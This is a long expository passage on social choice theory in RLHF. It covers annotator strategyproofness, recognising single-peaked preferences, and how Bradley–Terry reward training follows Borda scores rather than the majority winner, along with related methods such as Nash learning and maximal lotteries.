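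The usual reason to expect such preferences is that they are separable, meaning that what a voter wants on one coordinate doesn't depend on the others. Preferences over length and breadth of coverage may not be separable. Suppose three annotators' ideal values for length and breadth, on a scale from 0 to 10, are (2, 2), (6, 9) and (8, 2). Taking the median on each coordinate gives (6, 2), a long answer on a narrow topic. If the first annotator dislikes padding above all, they would prefer an answer of that length to cover more, and can get (6, 6) by claiming to want a breadth of 6.

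Separate medians can also produce an outcome that everyone likes less than some alternative. Suppose a response can include a worked example, a list of sources and a safety warning. Each of three annotators values a different one of these at 3 points and each of the other two at −1. If they vote on each feature separately, each feature loses by two to one, and the response with none of them is worth 0 to everybody. A response with all three would be worth 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 to everybody.

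With Euclidean preferences in a plane and an odd number of voters, the voters can't all prefer another point to the coordinate-by-coordinate median. A voter prefers a move away from the median only if their ideal point lies beyond it, in the direction of the move, on at least one coordinate. Fewer than half of the voters meet this condition on each coordinate, so the two groups together can't include everyone. With three coordinates, the three groups can include everyone, so it is possible for all the voters to prefer another point.

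### The median of fitted rewards

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the coordinate-wise median to RLHF. They assume that each response has d known features and that an annotator's reward is a weighted sum of those features, with weights that may be negative. The goal of training is to maximise the annotators' average reward.

They show with a small example why adding up the fitted rewards gives annotators a reason to lie. One annotator cares only about the first feature and another only about the second. Response *a* has feature values (1/2, 1/2) and response *b* has (3/4, 0). If both annotators are honest, *a* has a total reward of 1 and *b* has 3/4, so the model learns to produce *a*. But if the first annotator labels the comparisons as though they disliked the second feature, with weights of (1, −1), the total for *a* falls to 1/2 and *b* wins, which raises the first annotator's true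 reward from 1/2 to 3/4.

To prove that a strategyproof method may achieve only 1/k of the best possible welfare with k annotators, they turn an election into a training problem. There is one prompt, and each response has its own feature. Annotators value their favourite response at 1, their second choice at almost 1 and all others at almost 0. A strategyproof training method would then act as a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a rule either always picks the favourite of one annotator, the dictator, or only ever chooses between two fixed responses. Suppose everyone else ranks the dictator's favourite last and the dictator's second choice first. The dictator's favourite gives a total reward of about 1, while the second choice would give about k. A similar argument covers methods that choose at random.

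To avoid this result, the paper assumes that the model can vary the average value of each feature independently of the others, so the achievable combinations form a box. The election in the proof violates this assumption, because producing one response more often means producing another less often. Inside a box, a model that maximises a weighted sum pushes each feature to its upper limit if the weight is positive and to its lower limit if it is negative. Only the sign of each median weight therefore affects the result. Training becomes a majority vote on each feature, and annotators gain no extra influence by overstating how much they like it.

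In practice, the method estimates the weights from noisy comparisons. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to each annotator's labels and draws a region of plausible weights around each estimate. It then considers every median consistent with these regions and chooses the model whose reward is highest in the worst case. Noise can flip the sign of a median, so annotators may still have a slight reason to exaggerate. The most an annotator can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons per annotator, so halving this bound takes four times as many comparisons. The bound is also larger when an annotator's comparisons give little information about some features.

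A second theorem puts an upper limit on how far the trained model's average reward can fall below the best possible. The limit is the sum of one term proportional to √(d/k) and another proportional to k√(d/n). The second term grows with the number of annotators, so if there were ten times as many annotators, each would have to supply a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the term the same. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the method approaches the optimum with enough annotators and enough data.

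That conclusion doesn't hold in general. The proof assumes that the median of many annotators' weights approaches their average, which is true of symmetric distributions but not of skewed ones. In a counterexample using the three features from the previous example, a third of a large population has weights of (3, −1, −1), a third (−1, 3, −1) and a third (−1, −1, 3). The median weight on every feature is −1, but the average is 1/3. The method therefore removes all three features, although everyone would be better off with all of them, and adding more annotators or data doesn't help. The method still protects against lying, because that protection doesn't depend on the average.

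The box assumption is also hard to satisfy with real responses. A model usually can't add detail without adding length, or become more cautious without becoming less direct. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) treats exact strategyproofness as too restrictive and offers a weaker guarantee that limits how much a group can gain by lying, assuming each group cares only about how often the model gives its favourite response.

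In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) do without the box. They keep the weighted sums but assume that the deployed model only chooses between two responses. Each annotator's weights determine which response they favour in each choice, so the annotators in effect vote on every choice separately. This is strategyproof as long as extra votes for a response never count against it, because honest weights produce the vote an annotator wants in every choice and the annotator's welfare is the sum over all choices.

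When the model chooses between only two responses at a time, a cycle no longer prevents a decision, but following the majority can still be no better on average than tossing a coin. In the example with accuracy, clarity and safety, suppose the model faces each pair of responses equally often and follows the majority. The annotator who cares about accuracy gains one point when the model chooses A over B and another when it chooses B over C, but loses two when it chooses C over A. The total is zero, which is also the average result of coin tosses, and the same is true for the other two annotators.

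Wojtowicz and colleagues focus on a rule that lets a randomly chosen annotator make each choice. They prove that a single model can match this rule's average results, exactly or as closely as we like. In the worst case, the rule achieves only a tiny fraction of the best possible welfare, because a large majority with a weak preference can outvote a few people with a very strong one. They also tested the rule on the choices of 2,387 people who had compared language-model responses, after fitting each person's preferences with 15 features. In this test, the rule lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare, but both it and maximising total welfare left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

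## Detecting structure in rankings and what it saves in computation

A developer who has collected rankings may want to know whether any axis fits them. Five responses can be ordered along an axis in only 60 ways, not counting reversals, so a computer can try them all. With twenty responses there are more than 10¹⁸ possible axes, so the developer needs a method that builds the axis directly.

### Finding an unknown axis

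In a single-peaked ranking, the response ranked last must be at one end of the axis. Elkind and colleagues describe an algorithm that uses this fact repeatedly to fill in the axis from the ends inwards. For example, if three annotators rank five responses EDBCA, EDCBA and DECAB, then A and B must be the two ends of any axis the rankings share, because each is ranked last by at least one annotator.

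1. The only responses in last place are A and B, so they go at the two ends: A _ _ _ B.
2. Among the remaining responses, all three annotators rank C last, so C goes next to A or next to B. The first annotator ranks both E and B above C. Placing C next to B would put it between those two and create a valley, so C goes next to A: A C _ _ B.
3. D and E remain, and either order works. Both ACDEB and ACEDB fit all three rankings.

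The last step allows a choice because all three annotators rank D and E above everything else. Reversing the part of the axis that holds such a shared top group always produces another axis that fits, and every fitting axis can be produced this way. If the only top group of two or more responses that the annotators share is the whole set, the axis is unique except for its direction.

The algorithm stops without an axis if three different responses come last among those that remain, or if two annotators need the same response in different places. Suppose a fourth annotator ranks the responses EDACB. C can't go next to A because this annotator ranks both A and E above C, and it can't go next to B because of the first annotator's ranking. The economists Miguel Ballester and Guillaume Haeringer proved in 2011 that whenever no axis fits, the rankings contain one of two small patterns. Either three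 voters each rank a different one of three alternatives last among the three, or two voters conflict over four alternatives in the way the first and fourth annotators do over A, B, C and E. So when no axis exists, two or three rankings are enough to prove it.

The running time is proportional to the number of voters times the number of alternatives, so checking a large dataset takes little longer than reading it.

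### Recognising other restrictions

To detect single-crossing preferences, we can order the voters using the Kendall tau distance, which is the number of pairs of alternatives on which two rankings disagree. In a single-crossing order, the distance between two voters equals the sum of their distances to any voter between them. For example, ABC and BCA disagree on two pairs, BCA and CBA on one, and ABC and CBA on three. Since 2 + 1 = 3, BCA belongs in the middle. In Condorcet's cycle, any two of the rankings disagree on two pairs, so none of them can be in the middle. With n voters and m alternatives, the fastest algorithm that Elkind and colleagues give takes time proportional to nm log m. Fast algorithms also exist for group-separable and value-restricted profiles, and for preferences that are single-peaked on a tree or a circle.

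Recognising Euclidean preferences on a line takes more work, because an axis that makes the rankings single-peaked may not allow positions for the voters and alternatives that produce those rankings. For example, the rankings BCAD and CBDA are single-peaked on both ABCD and DBCA. On the second axis, the voters' preferences between B and C would put the first voter to the left of the second, but their preferences between A and D would put the first voter to the right. We can avoid this conflict by choosing an axis that is also consistent with the single-crossing order of the voters. Once we know the order of the alternatives, each preference between two of them places the voter on one side of their midpoint. This gives a set of linear inequalities, which standard software can solve quickly.

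Recognising Euclidean preferences in two or more dimensions is NP-hard, so most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can do it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the data. Even writing down the answer can be impractical, since some profiles that fit in a plane need whole-number coordinates with exponentially many digits. Methods such as PAL can still work because they look for positions that predict most choices and don't need an exact fit.

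### Incomplete rankings

Feedback data usually consist of comparisons between a few responses, not complete rankings. Fitzsimmons and Lackner (2019), in *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates*, call an incomplete profile possibly single-peaked if the missing preferences can be filled in so that one axis fits everyone. They prove that deciding this is NP-hard when voters may supply any consistent set of comparisons. It is still NP-hard if one voter gives a complete ranking, or if each voter ranks only some alternatives and gives no information about the rest. There are fast algorithms for rankings with ties and for ballots that list only a voter's top choices. If the axis is known, the problem is easy for any set of comparisons, which is another reason to propose an axis before looking at the data.

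If each annotator judges only one pair, every axis fits the data, so the data can't help identify one. An annotator who prefers X to Y might have X as their favourite, which is possible on any axis.

Incomplete data can also contain a majority cycle even when the complete rankings would not. Suppose the axis is ABC, one annotator ranks BAC, two rank CBA, and two say only that A is best. B beats A by three votes to two, A beats C by three to two, and C beats B by two to one. But the last two annotators can't rank B last on this axis, so a developer who knows the axis can infer that their full ranking is ABC. With their two missing votes added, B beats C by three to two and is the Condorcet winner.

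### How far a profile is from single-peaked

A single slightly unusual ranking can stop a profile from being single-peaked. Erdélyi, Lackner and Pfandler (2012), in *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates*, consider an election in which many voters rank ABCD and many others DCBA. Only the axis ABCD, or its reverse, fits both rankings. If one more voter ranks ABDC, which only swaps the last two alternatives of ABCD, the profile is no longer single-peaked, because this voter ranks C below both its neighbours on the axis, B and D.

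Majority voting still produces no cycle in this example, because the profile is single-crossing if we place the new voter between the two large groups. Preferences that fail the test for one restriction can therefore still have useful structure.

Exact fits are rare in practice, so researchers measure how much a profile would have to change to become single-peaked. Erdélyi and colleagues illustrate several such measures with 202 voters, of whom 100 rank ABCDE, 100 rank EDCBA, one ranks ABCED and one ranks EDCAB. The table combines their example with the complexity results that Elkind and colleagues report.

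| Permitted change | Needed in the example | Finding the minimum when the axis is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Delete voters | 2 voters | NP-hard |
| Delete alternatives for everyone | 2 alternatives | Polynomial time |
| Delete different alternatives for each voter | 1 per voter | NP-hard |
| Swap neighbours, counting all swaps | 2 swaps | NP-hard |
| Swap neighbours, counting the most for any one voter | 1 swap | NP-hard |

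The choice of distance should depend on why the rankings might not fit. If a few annotators were careless, deleting voters makes sense. If one response contains a mistake that only some annotators noticed, deleting that response may be enough. Swaps suit small errors spread over many rankings.

The first two results are reversed for single-crossing preferences, where deleting voters takes polynomial time and deleting alternatives is NP-hard. Under both restrictions, the easy problem is deleting whichever of the two, voters or alternatives, the restriction puts in order.

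The hardness results matter only when there are many alternatives. With five responses, a computer can try all 60 axes and count the annotators who don't fit each one. For larger sets, a fast algorithm removes at most twice as many annotators as necessary. If the developer has fixed the axis in advance, all the distances in the table take polynomial time to compute.

A profile can be a small distance from single-peaked and still contain a majority cycle. The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB form a cycle, but we can make them single-peaked by deleting one voter, deleting one alternative or changing CAB to CBA with a single swap. A profile has no cycle if deleting k voters leaves a single-peaked profile in which every majority leads by more than k votes, because putting those voters back can't reverse any majority.

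### Passing by chance

Small panels often produce single-peaked profiles by luck. With three alternatives, a profile is single-peaked exactly when at least one of them never comes last. Suppose n voters each choose one of the six rankings at random. The probability that a particular alternative never comes last is (2/3)ⁿ, and adding this up for the three alternatives gives 3(2/3)ⁿ. This sum counts a profile twice if two alternatives never come last, which happens when everyone ranks the third one last. The probability of that is (1/3)ⁿ for each of the three alternatives, so

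P(single-peaked) = 3(2/3)ⁿ − 3(1/3)ⁿ

For n = 3 this is 21/27, or 78 per cent, which matches the earlier count of 168 profiles out of 216. *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* (Lackner and Lackner, 2015) derives an equivalent formula for three alternatives, an exact formula for four, and bounds for larger numbers.

| Annotators | 3 responses | 4 responses | 5 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
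| 3 | 78% | 36% | below 15% |
| 5 | 38% | 4.7% | below 0.26% |
| 10 | 5.2% | 0.02% | below 0.00002% |

Lackner and Lackner conclude that even very small single-peaked datasets are unlikely to arise by chance. This holds when five annotators rank five responses, but not when three annotators rank three. Suppose a developer had three annotators rank three responses to each of 1,000 prompts and found that the rankings for 800 prompts were single-peaked. Random rankings would be single-peaked for about 778 prompts, with a standard deviation of 13, so the result would be only weak evidence of structure.

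Single-crossing is even easier to satisfy by chance. With three annotators and three responses, only the 12 profiles that produce a cycle fail, so 94 per cent pass.

Comparing a dataset with random rankings also overstates the evidence for an axis, because people who mostly agree will produce single-peaked profiles without having any axis in mind. Lackner and Lackner examine this with an urn that, for five alternatives, starts with one ball for each of the 120 rankings. Each voter draws a ball, then puts it back with 120 copies. The second voter therefore has about an even chance of drawing the same ranking as the first, and later voters tend to repeat common rankings. With ten voters, at least 43 per cent of profiles are single-peaked, although the model does not place the alternatives on an axis. Single-peaked rankings are therefore good evidence of an axis only if the annotators disagree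 substantially.

### Computing winners

Several voting rules are NP-hard to apply in general but easy to apply to structured preferences. The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters' rankings. The Dodgson rule chooses the alternative that needs the fewest swaps of neighbours in voters' rankings to become a Condorcet winner. The Young rule chooses the alternative that requires removing the fewest voters so that no other alternative beats it.

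If there is a Condorcet winner, it wins under Dodgson's, Young's and Kemeny's rules. It needs no swaps under Dodgson's rule and no removals under Young's. If the majority relation is a ranking without ties, it is also the Kemeny ranking, because on every pair it disagrees with only the minority, and no ranking can disagree with fewer voters. When preferences are single-peaked or single-crossing and the number of voters is odd, a developer can therefore apply all three rules by counting majorities, without finding the axis or knowing that one exists.

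When preferences are single-peaked on a tree, the Kemeny ranking is still NP-hard to compute, although the Kemeny winner is easy to find. Adding an alternative that everyone ranks first makes any profile single-peaked on a star with the new alternative at the centre, but ranking the other alternatives is as hard as before.

The axis helps in computing the Chamberlin–Courant rule, which selects a fixed number of alternatives so that voters like at least one of them as much as possible. Each voter scores the selection by their top choice in it, and in the usual version the score is the number of alternatives they rank below that choice. Suppose a developer wants to offer users two responses to choose from, and five annotators rank the candidates ABCDE, BCDEA, CBADE, DCBAE and DECBA. The best pair is B and D, which leaves out the Condorcet winner, C, and scores 3 + 4 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 18 out of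 a possible 20.

There are only ten pairs to check here, but there are more than 10 billion ways to choose ten responses from 50. For single-peaked preferences, an algorithm can build the selection from left to right along the axis. Suppose R is the rightmost response selected so far, and the algorithm adds N, which is further to the right. Only annotators who liked R best of the earlier selections can prefer N to all of them. Anyone who preferred an earlier selection to R, and N to that selection, would have a valley at R, which single-peaked preferences rule out. The algorithm therefore only needs to track the rightmost response and the number selected so far, instead of every possible combination.

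Single-crossing preferences also make the Chamberlin–Courant rule easy to compute, because the voters who share a favourite among the selected members are next to each other in the voter order. For group-separable preferences, some versions of the rule are still NP-hard. A restriction that prevents cycles may therefore not make other calculations easier.

### Asking fewer questions

Knowing the axis also makes it quicker to collect rankings. A developer can start by asking an annotator to compare the two responses at the ends of the axis. The less preferred one must be last in the annotator's ranking. The developer then removes it and asks the annotator to compare the two ends of what is left, and so on. An annotator whose ranking is CBADE would choose A over E, A over D, C over A and C over B, which determines the whole ranking in four comparisons.

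If the developer knows the axis, finding an annotator's single-peaked ranking of m responses generally takes m−1 comparisons. No method can do better in the worst case, since an axis permits 2^(m−1) rankings and each answer can at best halve the number that remain. For nine responses, eight comparisons are enough, whereas finding an unrestricted ranking can take at least 19. Conitzer's *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) shows that the number still grows only in proportion to m if the developer doesn't know the axis but has one other annotator's complete ranking. If the responses have known positions on a line and annotators prefer nearer ones, the number grows only with log m, because the developer can search for the annotator's position among the midpoints between responses. For nine responses, this takes at most six comparisons.

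Finding the Condorcet winner takes even fewer comparisons because, as Conitzer points out, the developer only needs each annotator's favourite. Comparing two neighbouring responses shows which side of the gap between them the favourite is on, so a binary search over nine responses takes at most four comparisons per annotator.

The method records a false ranking if an annotator's preferences don't fit the axis. An annotator whose true ranking is EADBC would choose E in every comparison, so the developer would record EDCBA, with A last instead of second. Data collected this way always look single-peaked, so they can't be used to test whether preferences are. The developer can check a recorded ranking by asking the annotator to compare each pair of neighbours in it. The ranking is correct exactly when all those comparisons agree with it. The method has already compared the top two, so nine responses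 need at most 15 comparisons including the check, which is still fewer than 19.

### Easier manipulation

The same structure can make it easier to work out how to manipulate a vote. Every reasonable rule for unrestricted preferences allows some successful lies, but finding one may be NP-hard, which some researchers have seen as protection. Under the veto rule, for example, each voter names their least favourite alternative, and the alternative with the fewest vetoes wins. If voters have different weights, a group that wants C to win has to divide its vetoes so that each of C's rivals receives enough, which is NP-hard in general. The calculation becomes easy if all ballots must fit an axis, because only the two ends can then receive vetoes.

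The effect depends on the voting rule. With weighted voters, working out how a group can manipulate a Borda vote or an instant runoff is still NP-hard when preferences are single-peaked. Working out which voters an organiser could exclude to change the result is easy under the veto rule but NP-hard under Borda. Erdélyi and colleagues note that manipulation often becomes NP-hard again when preferences are only nearly single-peaked.

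A developer with a small panel loses little when these computational barriers to manipulation disappear. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases as the numbers of voters and alternatives grow. An annotator who ranks five responses has only 120 possible ballots, and anyone who knew the other rankings could test every ballot on a computer. The median rule on an agreed axis protects better, because annotators can't gain by lying, however much computing power they have.

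## What reward-model training does with disagreement

Reward-model training ranks responses by their Borda scores rather than by majority vote, at least in an idealised setting. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for Bradley–Terry training on pooled comparisons. So even when a domain restriction guarantees a Condorcet winner, training may not give that winner the highest reward.

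### Why training produces the Borda order

The theorem assumes that the developer has unlimited comparisons, that every pair of responses is equally likely to come up, and that the model can give each response any reward. At the best fit, the wins that the model predicts for each response must match the wins in the data. If the model predicted too few wins for a response, raising its reward slightly would improve the fit, and if it predicted too many, lowering the reward would. So for every response x,

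sum over y of P(x preferred to y) = sum over y of (share of annotators who prefer x to y)

The right-hand side is x's Borda score divided by the number of annotators. The left-hand side is larger for responses with higher rewards, because a higher reward raises a response's predicted chance of beating each opponent. The rewards and the Borda scores therefore rank the responses in the same order. This remains true if the developer adds the usual penalty on large rewards.

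### A Condorcet winner that loses

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people choose a colour. Two rank the options red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green.

Blue is the first choice of a majority, so it beats both red and green, each by three votes to two, and is the Condorcet winner. Red beats green by five votes to none, so the majority ranking is blue, red, green. But red has a Borda score of 5 + 2 = 7, blue has 3 + 3 = 6 and green has 2 + 0 = 2, so standard training gives red the highest reward.

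Solving the equations for this example gives rewards of about 0.31 for red, 0 for blue and −1.24 for green.

| Comparison | Share of annotators | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |

The model gets each colour's total number of wins right, but it predicts the wrong winner between red and blue. Red's unanimous victory over green raises red's reward, and a single number per colour can't represent that red does very well against green and badly against blue.

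Reinforcement learning then magnifies the difference. When training penalises drift from the original model, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(reward/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to one. If the original model named each colour equally often and τ were 0.1, the trained model would answer "red" more than 95 per cent of the time.

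The preferences in this example are single-peaked on the axis green, red, blue. The first two voters rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. The profile also meets most of the other restrictions. It is single-crossing because it contains only two rankings, and group-separable because every voter ranks red and green together, either above or below blue. We can also place the voters and colours on a line so that everyone prefers nearer colours. Each of these properties prevents majority cycles, but even together they don't ensure that standard RLHF follows the majority.

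Rewards of 2 for blue, 1 for red and 0 for green would agree with every majority. Training does not produce them because the model is optimised to predict individual comparisons, and these rewards predict that 73 per cent of annotators prefer blue to red and 73 per cent prefer red to green, when the true figures are 60 and 100.

### The mix of responses

Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two and receive the higher reward. Adding green changes the result even though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue, which violates Arrow's independence condition. In RLHF, the result therefore depends on which responses the developer happens to sample.

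Suppose the developer draws both responses in each comparison independently from the same source, such as an earlier version of the model. The argument about predicted wins still works, but the rewards now rank responses by their win rate against a random draw from that source. If green makes up a share g of the draws, blue's win rate exceeds red's by 0.1 − 0.5g, so red gets the higher reward only when green makes up more than a fifth of the draws. A developer could therefore change the trained model's answer by generating more or fewer copies of a response that nobody ranks first.

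Omitting some comparisons altogether can have a similar effect. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) considers Condorcet's cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The fitted rewards put A first if the data contain only comparisons of A with B and B with C, but they put B first if the data contain only comparisons of B with C and C with A.

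Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study the same dependence on sampling in Identity Preference Optimization, a method that trains the language model directly on comparisons without fitting a reward first. Its solution increases the probability of responses with high win rates against the sampled ones. They prove that no fixed way of sampling always puts the Condorcet winner first. But for any particular set of preferences with a Condorcet winner, some way of sampling does. One way is to sample the winner almost every time. The winner then has a win rate of about a half, and every other response has a lower one because it loses to the winner. To do this deliberately, a developer would have to know the winner already or estimate it from earlier comparisons.

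They also identify a condition under which sampling can't change the order. Preferences are strongly transitive if, whenever the majority ranking puts x above y and y above z, the share who prefer x to z is at least as large as both the share who prefer x to y and the share who prefer y to z. A higher-ranked response then does at least as well against every opponent as a lower-ranked one, so its win rate can't be lower. The colour example fails this condition, since all five voters prefer red to green but only three prefer blue to green. Strong transitivity depends on the sizes of majorities, which single-peakedness and the other restrictions on rankings don't determine.

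Dichotomous preferences are an exception, because the majority margin between two responses equals the difference in their approvals. If annotators toss a coin when they see no difference, a response with more approvals has a higher win rate whatever the mix of sampled responses. Standard training therefore puts the responses in the majority order. This is the only restriction covered so far that helps both majority voting and Bradley–Terry training, but it requires annotators to have no preferences among acceptable responses.

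### What the near-certainty of cycles assumes

Liu and colleagues prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. Their theorem uses the Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight. An annotator ranks the responses from the top down, and the chance of choosing a response at each step is its weight divided by the total weight of all the responses not yet ranked.

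Suppose A, B and C have weights of 3, 2 and 1. The most likely ranking is ABC, with probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the least likely is CBA, with probability 1/6 × 2/5 = 1/15. All six rankings can occur, so three annotators can produce a cycle by chance. The probability of a cycle is 1 in 30 with these weights, compared with 1 in 18 if all the rankings were equally likely.

This probability is small for one triple, but a large set of responses contains many triples. Suppose 300 responses form 100 separate triples with these weights. The model orders separate triples independently, so the chance that none of them contains a cycle is (29/30)^100, or about 3 per cent. Cycles can also include responses from different triples, so the chance of having no cycles at all is even smaller.

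A domain restriction removes the first step of this argument. If B lies between A and C on a shared axis, nobody can rank the responses ACB or CAB. In the example, the Luce model gives these rankings probabilities of 1/6 and 1/10, and no positive weights can reduce them to zero. The theorem assumes that every ranking can occur, so it isn't evidence that restrictions fail in practice.

The Luce model also implies less disagreement than the result suggests. In the example, A beats B with probability 3/5, B beats C with probability 2/3 and A beats C with probability 3/4. In general, x beats y with probability equal to x's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the log weights as rewards. If enough annotators ranked a fixed set of responses with different weights, the cycles would almost certainly disappear and standard training would recover the correct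 order. The cycles in the theorem arise because a panel of fixed size has to rank more and more responses of similar appeal. They are a reason to distrust the majorities of small panels, but they don't show that the population's preferences are cyclic.

Lasting cycles require annotators who differ systematically, such as the three who cared about accuracy, clarity and safety respectively. A larger panel with the same mix of annotators would produce the same cycle. The theorem can't show whether such differences are common, which is an empirical question.

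### Training on majority labels

A developer with several labels for each pair can replace them with one label for the majority's choice before training. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the fitted rewards then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks each response by how many others it beats in a majority vote. The proof is the same as for Borda scores, except that every share of annotators becomes 0 or 1. In the colour example, blue has two majority wins, red has one and green has none, so training produces the majority ranking.

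This change lets training use a domain restriction. When there are no majority cycles or ties, the Copeland ranking is the majority ranking. A Condorcet winner always comes first because it beats every other response. In Condorcet's cycle each response has one win, so all three receive equal rewards. However, the developer has to pay for several labels per pair, and the resulting labels no longer show whether a majority was narrow or unanimous.

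Xiao and colleagues also suggest why ordinary RLHF works well despite the Borda theorem. They assume that exactly one annotator labels each pair, so every observed share is 0 or 1. Standard training is then the same as training on majority labels and recovers the Condorcet winner if there is one. They call this "largely incidental" because it results from developers' reluctance to pay for more than one label per pair.

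The explanation is weaker than it sounds, because a single annotator's label may differ from the majority preference of the population. Suppose that, for each pair, an annotator is drawn independently at random from the five people in the colour example. Red always beats green. Blue wins both its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and red wins both of its own with probability 0.4. In the remaining 24 per cent of cases, the three labels form a cycle. Training recovers whichever colour won both its comparisons, which is more likely to be red than blue. If one person drawn at random labels all three pairs, blue comes first with probability 0.6, because training reproduces that person's ranking.

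Training may also go back to ranking answers by Borda score when the model generalises across prompts. A reward model uses the same network for every prompt, so if many prompts ask for a colour in slightly different words and the network treats them alike, it has to fit all their labels with one set of rewards. The pooled labels would again show red beating blue 40 per cent of the time, and standard training would put red first. Collecting one label per pair therefore protects the Condorcet winner only to the extent that the model learns each prompt separately.

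### When rewards depend on features

The results so far assume that the model can give each response any reward, but a real reward model has to calculate the reward from the response's features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues study linear rewards, which are weighted sums of fixed features, in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024). They assume that each annotator's ranking also comes from a weighted sum, so the model could represent any one annotator's ranking. Even so, when every annotator prefers one response to another, Bradley–Terry training can give the preferred response the lower reward.

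We can see this in an example with four responses and two features. Two thirds of annotators give the first feature a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 4, and the other third give them weights of −1 and 0.

| Response | Features | Total for the two thirds | Total for the other third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 6 | −2 | 0.87 |
| B | (1, 1) | 5 | −1 | 0.53 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
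| D | (−0.01, 0.005) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

The larger group ranks the responses ABDC and the smaller group DCBA, so everyone prefers D to C. The fitted weights are about 0.34 and 0.19, which rank C slightly above D. To rank D above C, the second weight would have to be more than twice the first. Training won't make that change because C and D have almost identical features, so it would barely improve the prediction of this one comparison. The weights depend mainly on the comparisons involving A and B, where the features differ much more and the annotators disagree.

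With unrestricted rewards, training would rank D above C, because D has the higher Borda score. The linear model therefore does worse than the Borda rule here. The profile is single-peaked on the axis ABDC, and the majority ranking is also ABDC. A linear reward can produce that ranking, but training still returns ABCD.

Ge and colleagues prove that the failure occurs with a wide class of training objectives, including every strictly convex loss that doesn't already reach its minimum when rewards are equal. Training on majority labels partly solves the problem, because it recovers the majority ranking whenever a linear reward can produce it. When no linear reward can, this training may violate a unanimous preference, because majority labels don't distinguish unanimous preferences from narrow ones. Their own method fills in the ranking from the top, choosing for each place the response with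 the most majority wins among those that keep the ranking achievable by a linear reward that respects every unanimous preference. This method satisfies both conditions, and a computer can check each choice quickly.

A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily prevent violations of unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that they can still occur when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded weights. The violations also matter when the voters are written principles instead of people, because a response could be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher reward. Unanimous judgements should be common with only a few principles, whereas a large group of annotators will rarely agree completely.

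They also show that the choice of comparisons can prevent these violations. Suppose the difference between the two responses' features always has the same length and is equally likely to point in any direction. Then, under some further assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimous preferences, including on pairs outside the training data, but it can still contradict the majority ranking. Feature differences between real responses won't be spread this evenly, so a developer would have to select or reweight comparisons to come close to this condition.

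Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, leave the comparisons unchanged and add a separate correction to each response's linear reward. Their method finds the smallest total correction that makes the rewards agree with every unanimous preference and, if the majority preferences contain no cycle, with every majority preference. If there is a cycle, the method drops enough majority comparisons to break it but keeps all the unanimous ones, and it still ranks any Condorcet winner first.

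The corrections exist only for responses that annotators have already judged, so a developer can use only the linear part to score new ones. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a version that also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset from a deliberation experiment, the linear part of this version produced 16 per cent fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences than ordinary Bradley–Terry training. The guarantees don't extend to the linear part on its own, even though a developer would use that part to train a language model.

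### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, does not use rewards. The developer trains a network to predict how likely people are to prefer one response to another. The network predicts each pair separately, so it can represent a cycle of preferences. Two copies of the language model then compete in a game to produce the response that people would prefer. Training aims for an equilibrium, where neither copy can improve its chances by changing how it responds.

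Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that the equilibrium corresponds to a voting rule from the 1960s called maximal lotteries. A lottery assigns a probability to each alternative. It is maximal if, against any other lottery, at least as many voters are expected to prefer its outcome as prefer the other's. In the colour example, the maximal lottery always selects blue, whether or not green is available. In the symmetric Condorcet cycle, it gives each response a probability of one third.

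When three alternatives form a cycle, the lottery picks each with probability proportional to the winning margin between the other two. In the earlier example with 23 voters, A beat B by 1 vote, B beat C by 3 and C beat A by 7, so the probabilities are 3/11 for A, 7/11 for B and 1/11 for C. Standard training would choose C, which has the highest Borda score but is the least likely outcome of the lottery.

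Nash learning doesn't need a domain restriction, but a restriction affects what it produces. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties or a penalty for drifting from the original model, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. Otherwise the model varies its answers. They present this variety as a way to preserve minority preferences. But if preferences are single-peaked and the number of annotators is odd, there is always a Condorcet winner, so the model gives only that response and the variety is lost. The two people who rank blue last would then always get blue.

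In a cycle, maximal lotteries can also lower an alternative's probability when a voter ranks it higher. Suppose one of the two voters who rank CBA in the 23-voter example switches to CAB. A's margin over B rises from 1 to 3, which increases C's probability. The probabilities of A, B and C become 3/13, 7/13 and 3/13, so A's falls from 27 to 23 per cent. With Borda, moving an alternative up a voter's ranking always raises its score.

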